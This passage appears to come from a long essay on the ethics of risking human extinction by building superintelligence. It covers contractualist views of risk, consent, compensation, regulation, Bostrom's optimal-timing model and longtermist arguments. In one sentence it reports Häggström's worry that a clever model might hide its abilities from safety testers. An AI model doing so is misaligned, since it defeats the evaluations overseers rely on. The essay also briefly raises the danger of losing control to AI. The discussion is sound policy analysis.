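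On the ex post view, we must choose the first vaccine, because the second will almost certainly kill some children (about a thousand), and losing your life is worse than losing the use of a leg. Frick replies that if we were choosing for a single child, Ann, we would pick the second. Suppose full health is worth 10 units, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The second vaccine gives Ann an expected 9.99 units, and the first gives her 8. The same is true of every other child, so we could tell each family afterwards that we had done what was best for their child. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

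Rüger finds the argument seductive but rejects it. In his counterexample, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong boxes, disfiguring the people in them and lowering each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you must spare her. If the boxes are opaque, however, every hostage has higher expected well-being when the villain shoots at the weak box (about 9.62, compared with 9.52). On the ex ante view, you should then let somebody die, and Rüger cannot see why opaque glass would make that right.

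The same worry applies to AI accidents that would kill some people and spare others, such as an engineered pandemic. On the ex ante view, a company could justify a risk of millions of deaths as long as nobody knew who would die and everyone's prospects improved.

The ex post view has the opposite fault of forbidding too much. Endörfer discusses air travel, where planes occasionally drop debris on people who never fly. Someone will eventually be severely injured, and that person's loss outweighs the inconvenience to any passenger of not flying, so the view seems to ban flying. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that contractualist principles either are aggregation under another name or would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people eventually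 suffer and the risks they live with.

### When everyone would die together

Frick's vaccine example involves separate risks, so it is almost certain that some children will die and most will live. A risk of extinction has only two possible outcomes, and the theories give odd results when applied to it. One can see why by comparing the 1 per cent gamble with an activity that gives each of 8.2 billion people a separate one-in-a-billion risk of death.

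| | Separate one-in-a-billion risks | 1 per cent chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths | About 8 | 82 million |
| Chance that anyone dies | 99.97 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Ex post view | Forbids it, since nobody can compensate the dead | May allow people to discount the loss |
| Ex ante view | Allows it if each person gains a little | Depends on each person's gain |

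The ex post view might forbid the first activity and allow the second, which has ten million times as many expected deaths. Endörfer applies the view only to foreseeable harms, meaning those that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer. Below that threshold, he says, the ex post view may also permit people to discount a loss by how unlikely it is. A 1 per cent chance of extinction falls far below that threshold. Contractualists could lower the threshold, but they would then have to explain why many ordinary activities with a 1 per cent chance of killing somebody are acceptable.

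The ex ante view has trouble accounting for the number of people at risk. On this view, each person's objection to a 1 per cent risk is equally strong whether the risk falls on one test pilot or on all of humanity, and the objections cannot be added together. Most people think the risk to humanity is much worse. To explain why, a contractualist would have to appeal to the number of deaths or the loss of future generations, but contractualism was designed to avoid relying on such totals.

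Contractualists can still object strongly to a race between AI companies. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. If two more years of safety research would halve the danger with little loss of benefit, everyone has a complaint against a company that refuses to wait. Critics can make this objection without showing that any particular level of risk is too high.

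The legal philosopher Oberdiek raises a different objection, that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if no harm follows. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, Oberdiek compares this to laying traps where someone might walk, which leaves that person with fewer safe paths even if they never step in one. The reviewer doubts that risk reduces people's autonomy in this way, and the doubt seems reasonable for a small risk that changes nobody's plans. The comparison is also imperfect for AI, because people can walk around a trap they know about but cannot move out of a superintelligence's reach.

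### Whether a share of the gains can replace consent

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would share the risk, fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things turn out well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which says that policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially when nobody could compensate them for the harm, for example because they would be dead.

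This argument covers people whom other arguments for sharing leave out. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's reasons mostly give the dentist in Zurich little claim to a share, but a superintelligence could kill the dentist as easily as the girl in Azerbaijan, so both have a claim to compensation. The argument depends on the danger being real, so a company that proved its AI safe would owe nothing on this ground.

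Bostrom and colleagues also argue that generosity would become cheap. They imagine the world economy growing until 5 per cent of its output could pay for a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone, plus excellent health care. The income alone would require an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017. That is about six doublings, and they think superintelligence could greatly speed up growth. A country that rich could end poverty everywhere with 0.1 per cent of its income. Whether it gave anything at all would matter much more than whether it gave 1 per cent or 10.

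Even when giving costs little, someone has to choose to give, and rich countries could already afford to give more than they do. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want a guaranteed minimum. Like a windfall clause, it would be easier to agree on before anyone knew who would own the most powerful AI.

On the ex ante view, a fairly small share of the gains could make the gamble worthwhile for each person. Take someone whose life is worth 8 units on the scale from 0 to 10. A 1 per cent risk of death with no benefit lowers their expected well-being to 7.92, but the gamble becomes slightly worthwhile if success would raise their well-being to just over 8.08. With a 10 per cent risk, success would have to raise it to about 8.9, and with a 20 per cent risk, even a rise to 10 would only make up for the risk. The farmer who gets nothing can therefore object to any risk, while the executive might sensibly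 accept quite a large one.

But people may not value their lives in this way. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström predicts that most would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and some people with a terminal illness would surely accept.

There is also something callous about paying people in advance. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to falling debris. Jeb faced a one-in-a-million risk, and $500,000 would make up for the injury. An airline could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents beforehand and tell Jeb afterwards that it owed him nothing more. The expected payment is the same as if the airline had promised $500,000 to each victim, but Endörfer thinks only the promise treats Jeb decently. Nobody could pay or receive anything after an extinction, so people could only be paid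 in advance, for the risk itself.

Paying everyone in full in advance would also be unaffordable. If a life is valued at $10 million, compensating people for a 1 per cent risk of death would cost $100,000 each, or $820 trillion in total, about seven times what the world produces in a year. Companies could afford that only if their AI succeeded, so in practice they would be promising to pay later. The girl in Azerbaijan would bear the risk now and have to trust a foreign company to keep its promise.

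Even a reliable payment differs from consent, because a person who is asked can say no. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient and pay him generously afterwards, even if the operation's expected benefits outweighed its risks. If the gains are shared, the farmer no longer bears a risk for nothing, but he can still complain that nobody asked him.

### The risks of waiting

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker points out that we raise other people's risk of death whenever we drive to work or pass on the flu, and nobody thinks we need their permission. Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would amount to a ban on large projects and would have prevented much of the technological progress that made people rich. Driving differs from building superintelligence in more than the size of the risk, because most people endangered by cars also benefit from them, and voters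 can remove the governments that set speed limits.

A decision to wait also imposes risks that nobody agreed to. People could die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Bostrom has developed this argument in terms of life expectancy. A pandemic or a nuclear war might also happen during the wait. If anyone could veto a risk imposed on them, a person afraid of superintelligence could block its development, but a dying patient could also block the treaty that stopped it.

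Defenders of waiting can reply that failing to rescue someone is usually less serious than endangering them. This is plausible for a company that chooses not to build advanced AI, but less so for a government that forbids others to build it, since the government is then keeping patients from a possible cure. A better reason to favour waiting is that people can change their minds later. A country that had paused for two years could start again, although that would not help anyone who had died in the meantime.

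AI companies argue more narrowly that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it should be a careful developer. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports Coxon's view that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. If having a careful company in the lead cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 5, everyone would have reason to welcome it. But every company can believe that it is the responsible one, and the public might prefer that they all stopped.

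### What the public thinks, and how it could decide

In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data.

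These results count against any claim that the public has tacitly accepted the risk, but they don't show that the public has refused it. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a ban. Polls collect quick opinions, often from people who have never studied the question, and companies don't have to act on the results. The respondents were all American, and about 96 per cent of the people at risk live elsewhere. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, so a worldwide vote might not go the way cautious Americans expect.

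Liability law doesn't require companies to get anyone's consent, but making them pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to be careful. That incentive stops growing once the damages would bankrupt the company. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, a company worth $1 trillion would have nothing left after 100,000 deaths, so the threat of lawsuits would give it no more reason to prevent a disaster that killed a million people than one that killed 100,000. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the catastrophic risk while they still exist.

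Governments could also make AI companies buy insurance. Insurers would then have a motive to inspect their customers and charge reckless ones more. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, and it would lose no more money from human extinction than from any other disaster that bankrupted it. American law requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance but caps their liability, so the public would bear the worst losses.

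Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before it built or released a dangerous model. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that developers should have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than opponents having to show that they are not. Russell takes a similar position in an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), but admits that safety is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane. Häggström observes that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever model might hide its abilities from the testers. With evidence this poor, whoever has to prove their case will probably lose, so a strict licensing rule could work as a ban.

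A licence still leaves the decision to officials. A citizens' assembly would have ordinary people, chosen by lot, hear from experts and debate for several weekends before making a recommendation. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, an assembly of 99 citizens studied the issue and gave its advice, and the whole electorate then made the binding decision. A worldwide lottery for 100 seats would select about 18 people from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. No existing institution could make American or Chinese companies follow their advice.

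Häggström thinks companies should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, after elections in which well-informed voters focus on AI risk. That is a much more reasonable demand than unanimity, but a majority can be wrong to risk a minority's lives. If 60 per cent of people said yes, the other 40 per cent, about 3.3 billion people, would face the danger against their will. Children would have no vote, although they have the most years to lose.

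National legislatures currently come closest to having such a veto. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and he introduced one later that month with Representative Greg Casar. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) criticises it for covering systems that already exist. The bill has not become law and would not bind companies in China.

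*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments have an international obligation to regulate AI, partly because people might never regain control once they lost it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries halt advances in AI's abilities before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research. Under such a treaty, the government of Azerbaijan could have a say on behalf of the girl in the village, though how well it represented her would depend on whether her parents could vote it out.

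## The view that people alive today come first

About 170,000 people die every day. If a treaty stopped companies from building superintelligence for ten years, about 620 million people would die during that time, and a superintelligence might have saved many of them. The treaty could still be worth it if it prevented human extinction. But people who hold the person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now, have to weigh those deaths against the lives the treaty protects.

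Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long people alive today should want to wait before developing it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but will soon die without it.

Bostrom does not offer this as his overall verdict. He leaves future generations, and stranger questions such as the moral status of digital minds, for later work. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but said it might be part of a more plausible view.

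### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that did what its developers intended might discover how to reverse ageing, which would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. People would still die in accidents and from some diseases, but at that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average.

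Suppose that launching a superintelligence today has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Remaining life expectancy after the launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, so the launch raises life expectancy if this is more than the 40 years people would otherwise expect to live. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success adds only 20 years, so that people live for another 60, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

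Most expert estimates of the danger are below the first figure, but some are above the second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two much higher personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. Someone who believed either estimate would want to launch now only if the medical gains were likely to be very large.

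### When waiting is worthwhile

Launching advanced AI could also be delayed while safety research reduces the danger. In Bostrom's next model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year while they wait, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points, which outweighs the 2.5 per cent who die. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the first year lowers it by only half a point, so it is better to launch at once.

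The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m* − *n*) ÷ (*m* + *r*). Here *m* is the yearly death rate before the launch, *n* is the yearly rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk (0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year). With Bostrom's figures, that level is about 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent takes eight months to reach it, and one that starts at 50 per cent takes just over nine years.

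In the model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and halves every year, the best delay is only 3.9 years, because the danger soon becomes small. If the risk falls by just 1 per cent a year, waiting reduces it too little to make up for the people who die during the delay, so the best choice is to launch immediately, even with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

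Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their lives. The table gives the best delay when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
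| Later years count for less (3% a year) | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the extra years of life are far in the future. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one now, while the years that a failed launch would take away are close and count almost fully.

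The more life would improve after the launch, the shorter the delay people would want, because each year of waiting is a year of the worse life. But even if life became 10,000 times better, they would still want to wait while the risk was high and falling quickly, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy anything. If the improvement is large enough, discounting the future shortens the delay instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

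Risk aversion lengthens the delay again. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. He values each extra year less the more years a person already has, using a fairly mild curve from health research. In the simplest calculation, that curve would lower the break-even risk from 97 to about 93 per cent. In the last version of the model, a risk that starts at 50 per cent falls to about 21 per cent by the best time to launch.

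The model probably makes waiting look worse than it is. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76 per cent of the world's population dies each year, but Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent, more than three times as much. His figure gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die late in life. With the lower rate in the same formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent instead of 19. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is then around a decade, not eight months. The change is smaller if life after the launch is twice as good and people discount the future, but even then the best delay rises from nothing to a little over two years.

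### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they have released it widely. Researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their work, whereas earlier they have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on stronger ones. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easier problems.

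In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system is five years away, the risk starts at 20 per cent, and research reduces it by 5 per cent a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and slowly after that. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause before release is about nine months. If developers could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to build it and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. The risk at launch is roughly 10 per cent in both cases. Bostrom's strategy is therefore to develop the system quickly and take more time before releasing it.

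He also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In this model, the best launch date depends on the results. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, provided they are willing to act on bad results.

The strategy's weak point is its reliance on this willingness, because a company that hurried and then skipped the pause would launch with the full 20 per cent risk. Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, which might not be enough for even the nine-month pause.

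Governments could make a pause longer, but doing so could create other dangers. Bostrom worries that development might move to secret or military projects, that chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause until a sudden and more dangerous leap, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. A pause that came too early could also make people less willing to pause again when it would help more. He presents these as possibilities and gives no probabilities for them. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* offers a model in which even selfish countries would do best to pause once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. The threshold depends on how far ahead one of them is.

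### Why the old and the young want different dates

Averages hide a conflict between the old or sick, who may not survive a long wait, and the young and healthy, who probably will. The examples below apply the simple formula to people with different numbers of years left.

| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if success gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years |
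|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 25% |

Age hardly matters with the long extension, because even a 20-year-old has far more to gain than to lose. But if people gain only 20 extra years, an 80-year-old could sensibly accept a 50 per cent risk that would be terrible for a student.

They disagree more about timing. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and success gives everyone 1,400 years. By the formula for the best launch date, the person with nine years left should want to launch immediately, while the person with 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. About three-quarters of people in the first person's position would die during that wait. The formula may understate the disagreement, because it spreads the young person's risk of death evenly over a lifetime. A healthy person in their early twenties actually has less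 than a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next ten years.

Poverty, like old age, can make a higher risk worth accepting. Bostrom argues that people whose lives are hard have less to lose and would gain more from a world of abundance. If success adds 20 years of life and also makes life twice as good, the break-even risk for an average person rises from 33 to 67 per cent, and if life becomes ten times as good, it rises to 93 per cent. Bostrom also finds that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left, and so less time to wait, than the average person in a rich one, even though poor countries have younger populations. This gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years.

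### Priority for those with less time

Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off. Bostrom concludes that prioritarians who count only existing people should want an earlier launch than utilitarians who do the same, because he thinks the old, the sick and the poor mostly benefit from speed. For example, if half of a society has nine years left to live and half has 60, and the risk is 50 per cent as before, the best delay is about 3.6 years when everyone counts equally. It falls to about 1.8 years when gains and losses count double for those with nine years left.

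But the old are not obviously worse off. They have less time left, and if that is what matters, they should get more weight, but they have also already had more life than the young. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to count only the years people have already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The child doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years so far.

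Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people who are now around 80 may do worst by this measure. Younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress, and people over 100 have already lived longer than most others ever will. Comparing lifespans therefore also favours speed in rich countries. In poor countries, where more children die, he is unsure which age groups do worst.

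Some people believe that a full life lasts about 70 years and that living much longer adds little. On this view, the old have already had what matters, but an early launch could deprive the young of it, so the best delay is significantly longer. Bostrom suspects that the view is attractive mainly because old age now so often brings illness and loneliness. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, even in poor health, but it doesn't show whether someone's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as their thirtieth.

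### Who would get the treatments

Poor people gain these extra years only if the treatments reach them. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The average gain across everyone would then be about four hours of life, and the break-even risk would be roughly 0.001 per cent.

Less extreme assumptions also change the answer. Suppose a farmer with 40 years left to live has a one in ten chance of getting the treatment after a successful launch. Her break-even risk is 77 per cent if the treatment would leave her with 1,400 years to live, but only 5 per cent if it would add 20 years to her 40. Bostrom acknowledges that the citizens of a leading AI country might benefit more than others, but he treats this as outside his paper's scope, and he did not answer the commenter.

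The argument that speed helps the worst off has a serious gap, because the benefits might not reach them. Many children in poor countries still die of causes that doctors know how to prevent. A superintelligence might make treatments cheap enough for almost everyone, but patents, weak clinics or indifferent governments could keep them out of reach for decades, too long for someone with nine years left to live. The guaranteed minimum that Bostrom proposed with Dafoe and Flynn in 2020 would make his later argument much stronger.

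### Children and the survival of humanity

Bostrom's main model counts only the length and quality of people's own lives, but most people also want other things. Many would accept extra danger to themselves to protect a child. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that existing people want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end.

Bostrom's paper addresses the first of these. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the young also love parents and grandparents who would not live to see it, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. This reply is reasonable, though the effects may not cancel out for every family. He agreed with Kulveit that people care about the world's survival, but said this belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had not done.

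Concern for future generations makes a large difference. Another commenter reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, falling by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years before launching instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent, and they would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. They would not launch at once in any of the cases where Bostrom's first model favoured doing so.

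People's concern for distant generations is hard to measure. One participant pointed to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as evidence that most people put themselves and their living relatives first. Another asked how a politician would react to the news that everyone had become infertile but would otherwise live happily. Someone who strictly held the person-affecting view would have to see no loss in the end of humanity itself, but nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments still come closer to serving only their present citizens than to giving all possible future people equal weight. He is probably right, but there are positions between those extremes, and even modest concern for the future is enough to justify a longer wait. Giving future people full weight makes the case for delay much stronger.

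### Longer lives or higher incomes

The 97 per cent figure depends on a medical revolution that may not happen. Bostrom said in the discussion that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of risk. He also modelled death rates as falling as soon as a launch succeeds, although he expects clinical trials and production to slow the spread of new medicines from less advanced AI.

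The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), with more emphasis on income. In his model, a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner should stop when another year of growth is no longer worth another year of risk. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

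How long a planner should use a risky AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times a year's income at the start. If each doubling of income is as valuable as the last, the planner should use the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise about 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk would be a little over 4 per cent.

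The planner can accept much more risk if the AI also reduces ordinary deaths. A person with plenty of money gains little from more of it but may still gain a lot from another healthy year. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that longer lives are the main justification for taking a large risk. An AI that made everyone rich, but didn't stop them from dying at 80, would justify much less risk.

Models like these are easy to get wrong. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to let the planner pause while safety improved. A later correction reported a coding error and found that a pause was best in some cases where the original results had not shown this.

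People might also get longer lives without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would greatly change the calculation. If it became clear that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people could expect to be alive then. A commenter complained that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely this medical progress is. Bostrom replied, without giving figures, that longevity research had made slow progress so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late. Since AI systems already do original research in mathematics, the possibility of medical gains from less dangerous systems deserves more weight than it gets in the paper.

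The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Another commenter feared that a small group might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some outcomes are worse than death, the model's break-even risks are too high. But Bostrom points out that even if a launch failed and the superintelligence had the wrong goals, it might not kill everyone.

### Consent and the charge of recklessness

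Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent and calls the omission elitist. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can study which choice would serve people's interests without deciding who should make it, just as a patient may want to know the odds before deciding on surgery. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but launching advanced AI would endanger 8.2 billion people, many of them healthy, while surgery endangers only the patient.

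Another problem with relying on average life expectancy comes from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, which says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One commenter noticed that a plan certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each would then do just as well as a 97 per cent risk of killing everybody. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance. Both points are right, but they mean that a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

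Häggström's harshest criticism is about how the paper is likely to be used. He calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless advice by saying that he was only working out what one view implies. In the online discussion, Bostrom defended that method as normal in philosophy. He said that he had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers, although governments are even further from following that view.

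The method is normal, and Bostrom states its limits several times. But in his abstract he also says, without restricting the claim to one moral view, that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, and he ends the paper with a slogan in favour of moving quickly. Häggström fears that powerful people will take this as advice. He singles out Dario Amodei, who he believes is already strongly motivated to keep racing.

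## The longtermist view and the objection from equity

Bostrom's 2026 analysis counts only people who are alive now. His earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that humanity should be willing to wait almost any length of time for safety. Longtermists still build on that argument. Critics object that it lets the interests of people who may never exist outweigh those of poor people alive today.

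### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom begins with the number of people who could live beyond Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

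Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or delay technology by a few decades at most. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds about 1 per cent of the value of the whole future, so it would justify a delay of more than ten million years. But if only people alive today count, and none of them can expect to reach that distant future, then extinction is a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, and preventing it is one important cause among several.

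### The premises of strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) turned this reasoning into a general claim about how to spend money and choose careers. They argue that in the most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, which begins about a century from now, and does much more good there than in the near future. For comparison, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

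Their first premise is that the future will probably contain an enormous number of people. Their most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, which assumes ten billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, all on Earth. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, is so much higher because an average over possible futures depends mostly on the largest one. For example, a 0.01 per cent chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives.

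The second premise is that a life counts equally no matter when someone lives it. The third is that people can change the far future in a direction they can foresee. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable, so they look for "persistent states", which are conditions that last an extremely long time once they begin. Extinction is one, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Permanent rule by a superintelligence could be another.

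To estimate what AI safety work achieves, they assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Each $1 billion then lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. The table shows the expected number of lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100.

| $100 spent on | If 10²⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
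|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only the last column matters to anyone who doubts that people will settle space or create digital minds, and in that column only AI safety beats bednets. The AI safety row also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard data support their figures for AI. They also say that the neglect of AI safety is crucial to their case. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. The field is now much larger, so the next $100 probably achieves less.

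An action can do the most good without being a duty, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that people do have a duty here, because so much is at stake and the sacrifice is modest, at least for someone who is only choosing between charities. They reject atrocities committed for the sake of the future, partly because there is almost always another way to achieve the same good.

### What discounting does

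Governments usually give less weight to benefits that arrive later. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Environmental Protection Agency discounts by 2 or 3 per cent a year, and that the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3 and 7 per cent. A rate of 2 per cent reduces a benefit 100 years away to 14 per cent of its value, a rate of 3 per cent reduces it to 5 per cent, and a rate of 7 per cent reduces it to 0.1 per cent.

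Over longer periods, discounting removes almost all the weight of future lives. At 3 per cent a year, one death now outweighs 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. If the population stayed constant forever, the whole future would count for about as much as the next 33 years do without discounting. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about four months instead of ten million years. Greaves and MacAskill concede that a zero discount rate is "near-essential" to their argument.

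Discounting makes sense for money because a dollar invested today will be worth more later, and people in a richer future will probably need an extra dollar less. Neither reason makes a death in 2500 less bad for the person who dies. Longtermists can account for the possibility that humanity will be extinct by then by lowering their estimate of how many people will live in the future. The remaining reason to discount is pure time preference, which means caring less about people simply because they live later. Greaves and MacAskill report that nearly all moral philosophers reject it for well-being. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists in discounting, 38 per cent favoured a zero rate.

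Many people feel that they owe more to their contemporaries, just as parents owe more to their own children. That kind of loyalty supports a fixed preference for people alive now, rather than one that doubles with every 24 years into the future. Suppose future people each counted for a thousandth as much as people alive now. On the most cautious estimate, $100 of AI safety work would still do four times as much good as $100 of bednets. The case for longtermism therefore holds even if we strongly favour people alive now, but it fails if we discount the interests of future people at a constant yearly rate.

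### Fairness between generations

If later generations will be richer and more numerous, maximizing total well-being across all of time could require a poor generation to give up a great deal for people who will be much better off. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed a principle of just savings to prevent this. People choosing the rule do not know which generation they belong to, so they pick a rate of saving they would want earlier generations to have followed. Poor societies save less and richer ones more. The savings are meant to build and preserve just institutions, and once those are secure, nobody has to keep saving merely to make their descendants wealthier.

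Rawls's principle therefore gives future generations a strong but limited claim. A generation that used AI to set up a lasting dictatorship would violate it badly, but one that kept its institutions just could decline to settle other galaxies without violating it. Although Rawls was writing about saving within a single society, the same reasoning suggests that rich countries should bear most of the cost of making AI safe.

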